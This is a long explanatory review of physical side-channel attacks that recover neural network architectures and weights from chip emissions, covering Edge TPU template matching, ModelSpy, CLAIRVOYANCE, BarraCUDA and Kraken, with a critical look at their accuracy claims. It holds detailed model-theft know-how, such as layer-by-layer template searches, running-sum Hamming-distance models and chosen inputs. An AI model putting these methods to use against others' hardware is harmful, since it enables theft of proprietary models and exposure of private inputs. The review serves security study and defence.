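An attacker can recognize a network even when it processes one image at a time. In *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU*, Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024) placed a probe above the unopened chip of a Jetson Nano, an NVIDIA edge device, and recorded the emissions of 15 published image-classification networks. Some were easy to tell apart by eye. The three versions of DenseNet produced similar patterns but took different amounts of time. NASNet took about as long as one version of EfficientNet, but its signal often fell almost to zero.

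The researchers trained a classifier on five copies of each network and tested it on three others, all with different random weights. Given a single trace, it identified the network correctly in 99% of 900 tests, compared with about 7% for guessing. Because no test network shared its weights with a training network, the classifier must have learned to recognise the architecture.

The conditions favoured the attacker. The researchers trained and tested on the same device, fixed its GPU at a low clock speed and used a signal from the board to mark the start of each run. The victim also had to be running one of the 15 networks. A classifier like this always outputs one of the networks on its list, so it would label a custom design as whichever listed network it most resembled.

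Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues suggested that an attacker could get around this limit by running only the first layer of a network on their own device, then the first two, and so on, and seeing how each added layer changes the trace. They demonstrated this on a network with three fully connected layers.

### Building templates layer by layer

Kurian and colleagues used a similar idea in a full attack on Google's Edge TPU, a chip built to run neural networks in small devices. They listed 5,528 possible layers: 432 convolutions, 48 depthwise convolutions (which treat each channel separately), 48 kinds of pooling and 5,000 fully connected layers. To find the victim's first layer, the attacker runs each listed layer and records its trace as a template. A program slides each template along the victim's trace and calculates how closely the two rise and fall together. The best match gives the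 layer's configuration and where it starts in the trace.

The attacker then fixes the first layer and tries all 5,528 possibilities for the second. The order matters because a layer's trace depends on the layers before it. Kurian and colleagues found that the same pooling layer produced very different traces after a convolution with 8 kernels and after one with 32, because the 32-kernel convolution passes on four times as much data. An attacker who prepared every combination in advance would need more than 30 million templates for the first two layers. Working layer by layer takes 11,056, and the total grows in proportion to the number of layers.

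In tests on 18 image-processing networks with 28 to 242 layers, the method recovered every hyperparameter of 14 networks and at least 99.4% of the hyperparameters of each of the others, for an average of 99.91%. The mistakes were small. In MobileNet V2, for example, the only error among 308 hyperparameters was reporting 963 outputs for a fully connected layer that had 965.

NC State's *Researchers Demonstrate New Technique for Stealing AI Models*, a press release from the researchers' university, says that the technique could recreate a stolen model "with 99.91% accuracy". That figure is the share of hyperparameters recovered correctly, and it doesn't measure how often a copy would give the same answers as the original. The attack doesn't recover any weights.

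The figure also leaves out part of the architecture. In 17 of the 18 networks, some layers combine the outputs of two earlier ones by adding or joining them. The trace reveals this step and shows that one input came from the layer just before it, but the other could have come from any earlier layer. For additions, Kurian and colleagues found the source by setting the weights of candidate layers to zero and watching the signal weaken, but they did not explain how an attacker would do this to a victim's model. The method failed for joins, which only move data. The accuracy tests assumed that the attacker had guessed all these connections correctly. A wrong guess does not spoil the recovery of later layers, but the rebuilt network would be wired incorrectly.

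Each layer took about three hours, nearly all of it spent recording templates. At that rate, the 28-layer network would take three and a half days and the 242-layer network a month. The actual times may be longer, since the published list contains no 1×1 kernels, which MobileNets use throughout. Kurian and colleagues say the list can be extended, and they presumably did so for some of the tests.

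The attack requires close access. The researchers removed the board's fan and heat sink to bring the probe nearer to the chip. The attacker also has to know which software runs the model, send it inputs of a known size and be able to run other models on the same device or an identical one. The attacker does not need the model's outputs.

Kurian and colleagues disclosed the vulnerability to Google, which had partly funded the work and whose engineers gave feedback on it. Google knew of the findings but declined to comment on the record, according to Thomas Claburn in The Register's *Boffins trick AI model into giving up its secrets* (2024). The chip's emissions also reveal inputs, which Pankner, Gnad and colleagues have since recovered in *Leaking at the Edge*.

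### Kernels that aren't square

Every attack narrows its search by assuming that the victim's network is fairly ordinary. The survey by Horváth, Lauret and colleagues lists the usual assumptions: kernels are square, strides are 1 or 2, and the activation function is one of four common types. These usually hold, but engineers sometimes use rectangular kernels.

For a kernel of height h and width w moving one pixel at a time over a 224×224 greyscale picture, the number of multiplications is

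h × w × (224 − h + 1) × (224 − w + 1)

A kernel one pixel high and four wide therefore needs 4 × 224 × 221 = 198,016 multiplications. A 2×2 kernel needs 4 × 223 × 223 = 198,916, a difference of less than half a percent. An attacker who considers only square kernels will accept 2×2 because the trace seems to fit it. The recovered layer then has an output of the wrong shape, 223×223 instead of 224×221, which can mislead the search for later layers. If the attacker then recovers the four weights, the weights will also be in the wrong positions.

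Horváth, Lauret and colleagues ran both kernels on a programmable Xilinx chip. The averaged traces looked almost the same but differed slightly in timing. They then tried a 3×4 and a 4×3 kernel on a 28×28 picture. Both need exactly 7,800 multiplications, yet their traces were still distinguishable. One likely reason is that the two kernels read the picture from memory in different patterns. A trace can therefore be enough to identify a rectangular kernel if the attacker has recorded one from the same kernel for comparison. The researchers compared single layers under laboratory conditions and did not measure how often an attacker would identify the kernel correctly in a complete network.

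Including rectangular kernels doesn't have to make the search much longer. If the list for the Edge TPU allowed every combination of kernel height and width from 2 to 7, it would grow from 5,528 layers to 8,168. At the same speed, the search would take about four and a half hours per layer instead of three.

### Layers the attacker has never measured

A longer list doesn't help with a layer that the attacker hasn't thought of. Template matching would still return the closest match, and a classifier would still choose one of the labels it was trained on. The attacker might infer from an unusually low correlation that the list was incomplete, but not what the layer computes.

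How often this happens depends partly on the hardware. The Edge TPU supports a limited set of operations, so some unusual layers run as familiar ones. Kurian and colleagues found signs that hard-swish, a newer activation function, runs on the chip as a variant of ReLU. On a GPU, programmers can write their own kernels, and Maia and colleagues note that these would produce signals missing from the attacker's training data. Standard software that merges neighbouring steps to save time can have the same effect. The attacker can run that software and record the merged steps, but may not have access to a company's private code.

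A layer can also be unfamiliar because researchers have not yet studied it. The attacks in the 2024 survey all target fully connected or convolutional networks, including versions with one-bit weights, and none targets a transformer, the design behind current language models. Much of a transformer's computation is matrix multiplication like that in a fully connected layer, but an attacker would need separate templates or training data for its attention layers, which compare the parts of the input with one another.

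## Recovering the architecture from several metres away and through walls

An antenna across the room receives far less of a chip's signal than a probe on its package, and it also picks up emissions from other sources in the room. Two attacks have still recovered the layers and many of the hyperparameters of neural networks from desktop graphics cards at this range. Both use emissions that vary with the card's memory traffic, and neither recovers any weights.

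### Reading layers by eye

Liang and colleagues published CLAIRVOYANCE in 2022 and described it as the first attack of this kind, to their knowledge. They placed an antenna two metres from a computer with an RTX 2080, first unobstructed and then through a 16 cm drywall partition. The computer ran two well-known image classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet18, and the researchers identified the layers largely by eye.

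Convolutions are the easiest to spot. Their trace starts with tall spikes as the card moves a burst of data, then follows an arc and ends in a gap. The trace of a fully connected layer looks much the same from start to finish. Short steps such as ReLU and pooling barely show, so the researchers inferred them from the neighbouring layers. In the VGG16 trace, for example, the third convolution takes about half as long as the second, which suggests that a pooling step between them shrank the third's input. They inferred the ReLUs because designers usually put one after each convolution. In ResNet18, they could distinguish additions and batch normalisation, a step that rescales a layer's outputs, from convolutions but not from each other.

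The drywall partition weakened the traces, but the layers were still recognisable after the researchers reversed the clock's frequency sweep and filtered out noise. This is only a modest test of whether the attack works through walls, since drywall hardly absorbs radio waves at 1.7 GHz.

To estimate sizes, Liang and colleagues measured how long different convolutions last. These are four of their results for a 224×224 input with 64 channels:

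| Kernel size | Stride | Number of kernels | Average length (samples) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 1 | 32 | 14,192 | 363 |
| 5×5 | 1 | 32 | 64,895 | 1,108 |
| 3×3 | 2 | 32 | 9,658 | 271 |
| 3×3 | 2 | 64 | 10,047 | 143 |

One run is enough to tell the first two configurations apart, but the last two differ by only 389 samples, and their ranges overlap. If the lengths are normally distributed, an attacker who chose the more likely configuration after one run would be wrong about one time in six. Liang and colleagues suggest recording several runs in such cases, which should help if the variation is random.

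The last two rows also show that computing time on a GPU is only loosely related to the number of operations. Doubling the number of kernels doubles the multiplications but here adds only 4% to the time. The 64-kernel layer took longer with a smaller 96×96 input (12,316 samples) than with the large one, possibly because the software switched to a different convolution algorithm.

Liang and colleagues called the work preliminary. They gave no overall accuracy rate, and they knew in advance which two networks they were observing. But the emission was usable even when the card processed one picture at a time, as long as the picture was at least 96×96 pixels. With 28×28 pictures, they could not make out the layers even when the card processed three at a time.

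### Training on the attacker's own memory records

Xiao and colleagues replaced the human reader with a neural network in ModelSpy, an attack they presented at the 2026 Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). The attacker records the GPU's electromagnetic emissions without touching the victim's computer or sending it inputs, and doesn't need to know the input size or how many inputs the GPU processes at once. The antenna and receiver fit in a 20-litre backpack, and the recordings lasted 0.12 seconds on average.

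To learn to read traces, such a network needs many examples in which each moment is labelled with the layer that was running. Radio recordings are a poor source of these. The receiver isn't synchronised with the GPU, so somebody has to line up each recording with the layers. The examples must also cover many cases, because software can calculate the same convolution in several ways that produce different traces. In one 12-layer network that Xiao and colleagues recorded, the software used one method for layers 5 to 8 and another for the rest.

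The researchers got most of their training examples from a profiler, a tool that shows programmers what their software is doing on the GPU. The attacker runs it on their own card, where it records memory reads and writes. Each moment can then be labelled automatically, so a script can work through thousands of networks unattended. These records can stand in for radio recordings because the emission rises and falls with memory traffic. Real recordings are noisier, so the researchers added artificial noise to the memory records, then finished the training on a much smaller set of real radio recordings.

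Trained on radio recordings alone, the network labelled 92.5% of moments correctly and got 86.2% of hyperparameters right. Training it on memory records beforehand raised these figures to 97.6% and about 94%.

ModelSpy analyses a trace in three stages. The first uses a transformer to add context, since a brief dip is hard to identify on its own but may be recognisable as pooling when it follows a convolution. The transformer compares every part of the trace with every other part, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the trace's length. To reduce that number, ModelSpy shortens the trace beforehand and restores its length afterwards.

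The second stage labels each moment with a type of layer instead of choosing between complete networks, because there are far too many networks. With only five types of layer, there are about 10⁷⁰ possible sequences of 100 layers.

The third stage estimates the layer's hyperparameters with 11 small estimators, one for each kind of hyperparameter. The kernel size estimator chooses from a short list, while estimators for settings with many possible values estimate a number. Each estimator gives an answer at every moment while the layer runs, and ModelSpy keeps the most common one.

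### The networks in the test

Xiao and colleagues created 2,820 architectures with between 2 and 152 layers. Some were variations on well-known designs, including the image classifiers AlexNet, VGG and ResNet and the language model BERT. Others were random combinations of standard layers. For training, they collected memory records from 2,300 of the architectures and radio recordings from another 260. They kept the remaining 260 for testing and ran each of these ten times on each of five consumer graphics cards: the RTX 3060, 3060 Ti, 3070, 4060 and 4060 Ti.

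None of the test architectures appeared in training, so ModelSpy was not just choosing among the networks it was trained on. But the same process generated both sets, with the same types of layer and the same five input sizes, so the test architectures were new only in how they combined these elements.

The GPU also processed 64 to 784 inputs at once in these tests. Maia and colleagues' method needed large batches too, and Xiao and colleagues report no results for single inputs.

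### What the accuracy figures measure

ModelSpy uses three scores. Layer accuracy is the share of moments in the trace with the right label. Hyperparameter accuracy is the share of hyperparameters that are exactly right. Edit distance, which Maia and colleagues also used, is the number of corrections needed per step of the true network.

Layer accuracy can be high even when the recovered sequence has several mistakes. The digit classifier has 11 steps:

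convolution, ReLU, pooling, convolution, ReLU, pooling, fully connected, ReLU, fully connected, ReLU, fully connected

Suppose an attacker mistakes the second pooling step for a ReLU and misses the last ReLU. Correcting the sequence takes two edits, so the edit distance is 2 ÷ 11 = 0.18. But if each step's duration is proportional to the amount of computation, these two steps take up only about 0.4% of the trace, and the layer accuracy is still 99.6%.

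ModelSpy averaged a layer accuracy of 97.6% and a hyperparameter accuracy of 94.0% across the five cards. These tests used a separately trained version for each card, with the antenna in its default position one metre from the computer. The average edit distance was 0.14, or roughly one correction for every seven steps. When Xiao and colleagues retrained the method of Maia and colleagues on the same recordings, it had a layer accuracy of 87.1% and an edit distance of 0.49.

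Deeper networks were harder to recover. The edit distance was 0.046 for variants of AlexNet and 0.079 for VGG, but 0.15 for ResNet-50 and 0.20 for ResNet-101. A standard ResNet-101 has about 340 steps, counting every convolution, normalisation, activation and addition, so a distance of 0.20 means nearly 70 corrections.

Hyperparameter accuracy was at least 89.6% for convolutional networks and transformers, 84.2% for fully connected layers and 78.3% for LSTMs, an older design for text and other sequences that runs as many very short operations.

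Like Maia and colleagues, the researchers rebuilt four image classifiers and trained the copies on the same data as the originals. The copies, including the one of ResNet-101, scored within one percentage point of the originals. Either ModelSpy recovered that ResNet-101 much more accurately than the average variant, or a network can score well on this test even with many of its steps wrong.

Xiao and colleagues say that ModelSpy recovers the "complete architecture", by which they mean the number of layers, their types and their hyperparameters. They don't include the connections between layers, which the attack on the Edge TPU also fails to recover. For example, ModelSpy can detect an addition in a ResNet, but they don't explain how an attacker would find out which earlier layer feeds into it. The recovered architecture is therefore incomplete for networks with such shortcuts.

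### Distance and interference

The tests under harder conditions used only the RTX 3060 Ti card and 100 of the test networks. The fairest comparison is with this card's scores at the default position, in the first row of the table.

| Condition | Layer accuracy | Hyperparameter accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Default position, 1 m | 97.1% | 88.4% |
| 5 m | 86.7% | 81.7% |
| 7 m | 42.3% | – |
| Behind wood | 96.0% | 87.7% |
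| Behind glass | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Behind concrete | 96.1% | 85.7% |
| Wi-Fi access point 1 m from the computer | 88.4% | 80.7% |
| Wi-Fi access point 2 m from the computer | 96.6% | 85.5% |

Xiao and colleagues put the attack's working limit at six metres. Performance drops abruptly between five and seven metres, although the extra distance would weaken the signal by only about 3 dB in open space. Near the limit, a small change in the room or the equipment could therefore determine whether the attack works.

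The results at five metres are also weaker than they look. The older method had a layer accuracy of 87.1% but still needed about one correction for every two steps. ModelSpy's layer accuracy at five metres was similar, at 86.7%. Its mistakes may be of a different kind, but the paper gives no edit distance for this range. Hyperparameter errors also add up. If they were independent, an attacker targeting a network with 20 hyperparameters would get them all right 29% of the time at an accuracy of 94.0%, but less than 2% of the time at 81.7%.

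Summaries of the work tend to present the best accuracy alongside the longest distance. In the abstract, Xiao, Feng and colleagues give the 97.6% and 94.0% figures and the working distance of up to six metres in one sentence. AlphaGalileo's *AI Blueprints Stolen with a Single Antenna... Countermeasures Also Proposed*, a press release about the work, claims "high accuracy from up to 6 meters away or through walls" and then gives the 97.6% figure. Xiao and colleagues' conference slides are clearer, giving 81.7% at five metres.

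The six-metre limit applies to this equipment, so greater distances aren't necessarily safe. Xiao and colleagues report that the attack worked from more than ten metres away in a preliminary experiment with a larger, more directional antenna, but they give no accuracy figure. Zhan and colleagues had already recognised websites from six metres away, which is an easier task but shows that a useful signal travels that far.

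Interference from a Wi-Fi access point reduced both scores by about eight percentage points when the access point was one metre from the computer, but made little difference at two metres. The access point was handling a download on the channel nearest to the frequencies that ModelSpy recorded.

### What "through walls" means

ModelSpy's layer accuracy through each of the three kinds of wall stayed within about one percentage point of its accuracy without a wall. The paper gives no separate distance for these tests, so the antenna was presumably still about a metre from the computer. The results therefore suggest that someone in the next room could carry out the attack if the antenna and the computer were both close to the wall, but they don't show that it works through a wall from six metres away.

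ModelSpy worked surprisingly well through the concrete wall. By the International Telecommunication Union's formulas, 15 cm of solid concrete weakens a signal at this frequency by nearly 19 dB, as much as moving the antenna from one metre away to almost nine. Yet without a wall, ModelSpy was already failing at seven metres. Some of the signal may have come around the wall. The wall may also have been hollow, or the researchers may have used a different antenna, since they had two types. They didn't publish the signal strength on each side of the wall, which would help explain the result. The test shows that an ordinary concrete wall can't be relied on to stop the attack, but not how much protection such a wall gives.

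Some press coverage overstated the attack. A photo caption in Popular Science's *How hackers can break into AI servers with an off-the-shelf antenna* says that a hacker in the hallway could "steal an AI model through a concrete wall", but the article itself explains that the attack reveals only the architecture. The headline is also misleading, because the researchers tested desktop graphics cards and didn't break into anything.

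### Different software and different GPUs

ModelSpy is much less accurate when the victim uses a different software library from the one the attacker trained on. The two main neural network libraries, PyTorch and TensorFlow, carry out the same layer in different ways. When Xiao and colleagues trained ModelSpy on PyTorch and tested it on TensorFlow, layer accuracy fell to 66.9% and hyperparameter accuracy to 65.3%. In the other direction, the figures were 82.8% and 68.3%. Training on both libraries raised layer accuracy to at least 95% on each. An attacker can do this in advance, because both libraries are free and memory records can be collected automatically.

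The choice of GPU matters in a similar way. These are the averages when the researchers trained on one card and tested on another:

| Training card and victim's card | Layer accuracy | Hyperparameter accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both from the 30 series | 91.6% | 84.1% |
| Both from the 40 series | 85.5% | 79.6% |
| One from each series | 70.5% | 67.7% |

The paper's text reverses the two layer accuracies reported for cards from the same series; the values shown here match its full grid of results. In their slides, Xiao and colleagues claim successful transfer only within a generation.

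An attacker who knows which card the victim uses can buy the same one. Otherwise, the card's emissions may help to identify it. Zhan and colleagues point out that different cards run their memory at different sets of frequencies, so an eavesdropper can narrow down the possibilities by checking which frequencies appear. A mismatch in hardware or software is therefore mostly an obstacle to attackers who haven't prepared.

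### Unfamiliar layers and merged steps

Like the close-range attacks, ModelSpy has trouble with layers missing from its training data, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge. They give the example of layers with even-sized kernels, which an attacker could easily add to the training set.

Steps that the software merges into a single GPU kernel are a smaller problem. The researchers treat each combination as another type of layer, with a label such as "convolution plus ReLU". They report that accuracy hardly changed in their experiments, apart from occasional mistakes with batch normalisation, but they don't give figures.

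### Many GPUs and data centres

All of these experiments used one graphics card in a desktop computer. Large models often run on several GPUs. In pipeline parallelism, a common arrangement, the first GPU runs the first group of layers and passes its results to the second, and so on. While the second GPU works on one batch, the first can start on the next. A single antenna would receive the sum of the GPUs' emissions, in which signals from different parts of the network overlap in time.

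Xiao and colleagues suggest using several antennas to separate the GPUs, but they haven't tried it, and their slides list it as an open challenge. It would probably be hard, because cards of the same type emit at nearly the same frequencies and may be only centimetres apart in a server. Operators can also split a single layer between GPUs, in which case even a clean recording of one GPU would give the wrong size for the layer.

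Data-centre GPUs differ from gaming cards in ways that may weaken the signal. The A100 has its memory in the same package as the processor, so the wires between them are much shorter than on a gaming card and probably radiate less. A server also has a metal case and usually stands in a rack with many similar machines. None of the long-range experiments included a data-centre GPU, and a six-metre range for a gaming card in an office is weak evidence of the range in a server hall.

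The attack is more plausible against computers outside data centres. Xiao and colleagues mention proposals to run neural networks in roadside equipment such as lamp posts, where an attacker could set up a large antenna with little risk of being noticed. An office workstation with a gaming card is even more similar to what they tested.

### Language models

Xiao and colleagues say their attack is the first to recover transformer architectures from a side channel. They tested it on random transformers and variants of BERT, and the average edit distance was 0.093. BERT is a 2018 language model that analyses text rather than writing it, and it is far smaller than the models behind current chatbots.

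For newer models, the paper contains only example traces, one labelled "Llama" and another "ChatGPT". Both show a repeating pattern, as expected from a stack of similar layers, but the researchers don't report reconstructing either model. ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's servers and can't be downloaded, so the trace with that label presumably comes from a related open model such as GPT-2.

BERT processes a whole text in one pass, but a chatbot runs through all its layers again for each token, or piece of a word, that it writes, so its trace gives an eavesdropper many repetitions to average. When the chatbot serves one user, however, each pass after the first handles a single token, and the time a layer takes depends mostly on loading its weights from memory. ModelSpy was trained on large batches, so its estimates might not be accurate in this case.

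An attacker targeting a language model may also need only to recognise a published design. Adnan Siraj Rakin, who studies side-channel attacks at Binghamton University, argues in Computer Architecture Today that most practical applications use some version of an existing model, such as Llama. Rakin also expects new GPUs and new kinds of model to require new side-channel methods, so a method that works on one generation may not work on the next.

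Newer work has targeted secrets other than the architecture. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes using electromagnetic emissions to recover a user's prompts and the model's answers from a small Llama model on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer. This threatens the privacy of the conversation, since the model's architecture was already public. The RTX 4090 measurements from up to a metre away were mainly an attempt to find traces of the weights.

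No independent team appears to have repeated either CLAIRVOYANCE or ModelSpy. They support each other to some extent, since separate groups found recognisable layers in the emissions of different NVIDIA cards at different frequencies. Xiao and colleagues have released their code and recordings, so others can recalculate the main results and those for distance and walls. This can reveal a mistake in the analysis, but only new recordings in other buildings would show whether the range and the result through concrete hold elsewhere.

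## Recovering the weights

To recover weights, an attacker must measure the effect of individual numbers on a chip's emissions, which is far smaller than the effect of a change from one layer to the next. Horváth, Lauret and colleagues found that every physical attack on weights in their 2024 survey used some form of differential power analysis. The usual form is correlation power analysis, which works on electromagnetic emissions as well as power consumption. It recovers one weight or a small group of weights at a time, and the attacker must know the architecture and the inputs.

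### One multiplication, step by step

A chip stores a number as bits, and the energy it uses to handle the number depends on those bits. A number's Hamming weight is the number of 1s in its binary form, so 13 (1101) has a Hamming weight of 3. On many microcontrollers, the wires that carry data return to zero before each instruction, so their emission varies with the Hamming weight of the next number they carry. A register's emission instead varies with the Hamming distance, the number of bits that change when a new value replaces the old one. The Hamming distance from 13 (1101) to 7 (0111) is 2.

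Suppose a chip multiplies known inputs by a secret weight, and the attacker knows only that the weight is a whole number from 1 to 7. The attacker runs the chip with inputs 1, 3, 5, 7 and 11. At the moment of multiplication, the signal measures 21, 18, 41, 32 and 20, in arbitrary units.

The attacker then tries each possible weight in turn. A weight of 5 would give the products 5, 15, 25, 35 and 55, whose Hamming weights are 2, 4, 3, 3 and 5. These are the predictions for that guess. The attacker compares them with the measurements by calculating the correlation

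ρ = Σ(hᵢ − h̄)(tᵢ − t̄) / √(Σ(hᵢ − h̄)² × Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

where hᵢ is the prediction for input i, tᵢ is the measured signal, and h̄ and t̄ are their averages. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise and fall exactly together, and a correlation near 0 means that they are unrelated.

| Guessed weight | Predicted Hamming weights | Correlation with the signal |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or 6 | 2, 2, 4, 3, 2 | 0.99 |
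| 1, 2 or 4 | 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 2, 4, 3, 3, 5 | −0.35 |
| 7 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 4 | −0.36 |

Finally, the attacker ranks the guesses by correlation and takes the top one. The key rank is the true value's position in this ranking, counting from 0. Researchers use it to judge how well an attack works, but a real attacker can't calculate it without already knowing the weight.

Real signals are much noisier than in this example, because most of the emission comes from other activity on the chip. Even the correct guess may have a correlation of only 0.01. The correlations of wrong guesses scatter around zero by chance, by about 1/√N, where N is the number of traces. With 200,000 traces the scatter is about 0.002, so a correlation of 0.01 stands out. If the correlation were half as large, the attacker would need four times as many traces to distinguish it as clearly.

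### Why attackers target running sums

Collecting more traces would never distinguish 3 from 6 in the table. Doubling a binary number only adds a zero at the end, so 6x has the same Hamming weight as 3x for every input x. With an input of 5, for example, the products are 15 (1111) and 30 (11110).

Attackers get around this by predicting the running sum instead of the product. A convolution or a fully connected layer adds up its products one after another:

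sⱼ = sⱼ₋₁ + wⱼxⱼ

Suppose the attacker has already recovered the earlier weights and knows that the sum is 10 when the input 5 arrives. A weight of 3 would bring the sum to 25 (11001), and a weight of 6 would bring it to 40 (101000). These have Hamming weights of 3 and 2, and their Hamming distances from 10 are also 3 and 2. The two guesses now give different predictions, and over many inputs only the right one keeps matching the signal. Horváth, Lauret and colleagues recommend modelling the update of the sum for this reason.

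The attacker has to recover the weights in order, because each prediction depends on the running sum. That sum normally starts at zero, so after the first weight it is just the product, and the attacker still can't distinguish 3 from 6. Horvath and colleagues suggest guessing the first two weights together, which for 8-bit weights means 65,536 combinations instead of 256.

### Testing for a leak

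Before trying to recover a weight, researchers usually check whether it affects the signal at all, and at what moment. The standard check is the fixed-versus-random t-test. On a device they control, the researchers record one set of traces with the weight fixed and another with a new random weight in each run, while everything else stays the same. For each moment in the trace, they calculate

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(v₁/n₁ + v₂/n₂)

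where m₁ and m₂ are the average signals in the two sets, v₁ and v₂ are the variances, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of traces. By convention, a value of t above 4.5 or below −4.5 indicates a leak.

Chance produces such a value about seven times in a million. Some traces in *BarraCUDA* have 400,000 points, so two or three in each would cross the threshold by chance if the points were independent. Horvath and colleagues therefore used correlation to confirm the leaks for a few weights.

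The t-test shows that the signal depends on the weight, but it doesn't recover the weight or rank its possible values. A leak it detects may still be too weak or too complicated to exploit. The tester also has to set the weight, which an attacker can't do on the victim's device. The same test can detect whether the signal depends on the input if the tester compares fixed and random inputs instead of weights.

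### Weights from microcontrollers

In *CSI NN* (2019), Batina and colleagues recovered weights from the two microcontrollers on which they had counted neurons. Each weight was a 32-bit floating-point number, with a sign bit, 8 exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. It could take more than four billion values, but the 8-bit chip handled it one byte at a time, so the researchers could attack each byte separately. They also assumed that the weights lay between −5 and 5 and at first searched to only two decimal places.

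About a thousand traces were enough in the examples from the 8-bit chip. The 32-bit chip needed twice as many, which added about 20 seconds to the attack. In one case the true weight was 0.89 but the attack ranked 0.890625 first. An error that small, less than a tenth of a percent, makes almost no difference to the network's answers, whereas one wrong bit makes a cryptographic key useless.

Batina and colleagues also report results for complete networks. One was a digit classifier with four hidden layers of 200 neurons each and about 279,000 weights. The recovered copy classified 98.15% of test digits correctly, compared with 98.16% for the original, and the average error per weight was 0.0025. For a small convolutional network with 8-bit weights, the copy's accuracy was 78.11% and the original's was 78.47%. The attack needed about 50,000 traces to distinguish the correct value of one of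 this network's weights from wrong guesses, or 10,000 if the chip shortened the product to eight bits before storing it.

These microcontrollers do one multiplication at a time, whereas parallel hardware does many at once, so their signals mix. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026) describes an attack on a systolic array, a grid of multipliers that work simultaneously. The attack reduced the noise from this mixing by running several correlation analyses in sequence.

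### BarraCUDA

Horvath and colleagues presented BarraCUDA at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025. To their knowledge, it was the first physical side-channel attack to recover weights from a GPU. They targeted the two Jetson edge devices, which ran a slightly modified EfficientNet-B0, a published image classifier, with random weights. The attacker could remove the heat sink to place a probe close to the chip, and could study the leak in advance on an identical board, called a profiling device.

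The profiling device matters because the attacker has to know how the GPU adds up the products. Horvath and colleagues worked this out from the compiled software, then used t-tests to find when each running sum leaked.

The difficulty of recovering the weights depends on how many are used in each update of a sum. On the Jetson Nano, the weights were 16-bit floating-point numbers, and each update used only one. There are 35,330 such numbers between −5 and 5, few enough for an attacker to try them all. The Orin Nano used 8-bit integers, but a single instruction multiplied four pairs of numbers and added all four products to the sum. An attacker has to guess four weights together to predict the result, which gives 256⁴ combinations, or about 4.3 billion.

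This problem did not arise in the first layer because its input had one channel, and each sum depended on a single weight. For a fully connected layer with 784 inputs, the researchers chose inputs in which three of every four numbers were zero. A weight multiplied by zero adds nothing to the sum, so only 256 guesses remained.

| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Weight format | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit integer |
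| Parameters recovered from EfficientNet-B0 | 9,564, in two layers | 316, in one layer |
| Most traces needed | 20 million | 3 million |
| Time to record and align the traces | 11 to 12 days | 2 days |
| Computing time per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |

The attack on the Orin Nano needed about 300,000 traces on average, far fewer than the maximum. Processing 16 pictures at once instead of one raised the requirement to only 500,000, because a small GPU runs most of the extra threads in turn. A large GPU would run more of them at the same time, and Horvath and colleagues expect that an attacker might need several probes to cover it.

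They did not recover any biases from the Orin Nano, or any weights from its second layer. The software stored the biases as 32-bit floating-point numbers, which again meant more than four billion guesses. In the second layer, each sum depends on four weights. An attacker can't set the inputs of a deeper layer directly but could isolate one weight by keeping only the traces in which the other three inputs happen to be zero. The researchers did not test this, but ReLU produces many zeros. If half of the inputs were zero, independently of each other, one trace in eight would have zeros in all three places, and collecting 300,000 useful traces would take 2.4 million recordings.

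NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and recommended that users prevent physical access to their devices.

### Modelling a whole warp

BarraCUDA attacked the GPU's general-purpose arithmetic units, but large networks mostly use tensor cores, newer units that multiply small matrices in a single instruction. *Kraken*, a 2026 conference paper, attacked tensor cores on the same model of Orin Nano at a higher clock speed. The victim was a two-layer convolutional network with 32 kernels of 3×3 in each layer. The attack recovered all 32 × 9 = 288 weights in the first layer and did not target the second.

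The attack again relied on chosen inputs. Each sum depended on four weights, so Horvath and colleagues set three of the four inputs to zero and recovered one 8-bit weight at a time. They expect an attack without control over the inputs to need more traces as well as more guesses.

One improvement was a better prediction of the signal. BarraCUDA predicted the emission from a single thread and treated the rest as noise. But a warp's threads work together, and in this network a single instruction multiplied each weight by 16 different inputs at once. Kraken adds up the predicted changes in all 16 results:

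P = HD(s₁, s₁′) + HD(s₂, s₂′) + … + HD(s₁₆, s₁₆′)

where HD is the Hamming distance, and each s and s′ are a running sum before and after the instruction. If the 16 changes were independent and contributed equally, this would make the correlation four times as high as predicting one of them, and the attacker would need about a sixteenth as many traces. Real changes are not so uniform, and the emission also includes results that depend on other weights.

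The other improvement was to combine several uses of one weight. A convolution reuses each weight across the picture, in many instructions at different moments. Horvath and colleagues added the predictions for two or three of these moments, added the measured signals and squared their sum, then correlated the two results. The weight affects the signal each time, while some of the noise changes between moments and tends to cancel out. For one weight, combining three moments ranked the true value first after just over 10,000 traces. The method is limited because only some of the uses leak at any one probe position.

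It is hard to tell how much the better prediction helped on average. *Kraken* gives an average of 300,000 traces in one sentence and 100,000 in the next, and contrasts the lower figure with "millions" for BarraCUDA. But BarraCUDA's average for 8-bit weights was 300,000, and the millions were its maximum. The higher figure in *Kraken* may therefore refer to BarraCUDA, in which case the average fell by a factor of three. The two attacks also used different clock speeds and arithmetic units, so comparing their averages doesn't isolate the effect of the better prediction.

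### A language model from a metre away

Horvath and colleagues made their far-field measurements of the RTX 4090, a gaming card, while it ran Llama 3.2 1B, an open language model with about a billion weights.

Each token that the model generated was easy to see as a separate stretch of the trace. The first token took the longest, and larger batches made each stretch longer. A t-test with 50,000 traces detected the effect of the inputs. In this test, the GPU processed 32 copies of the same input at once, which should strengthen the signal.

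The researchers targeted the query, key and value matrices of the first attention layer. The antenna was a metre from the chip, with glass in between. They recorded two million traces, 500 for each of 4,000 different inputs, and averaged the traces for each input. Each sum in this software depends on eight weights. The researchers assumed that the attacker already knew seven of them and tried to recover the eighth, which had 5,106 possible values.

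The true value had a key rank of 0 for the query matrix, 4 for the key matrix and 11 for the value matrix, so an attacker who took the top guess would have been right only for the query weight. The ranks are still evidence of a leak, because a random ranking would put the true value in the first 12 places only about 0.2% of the time. Horvath and colleagues present the three weights as examples and don't give a success rate for a larger set. They say that exploiting the leak from this distance is "not yet practical".

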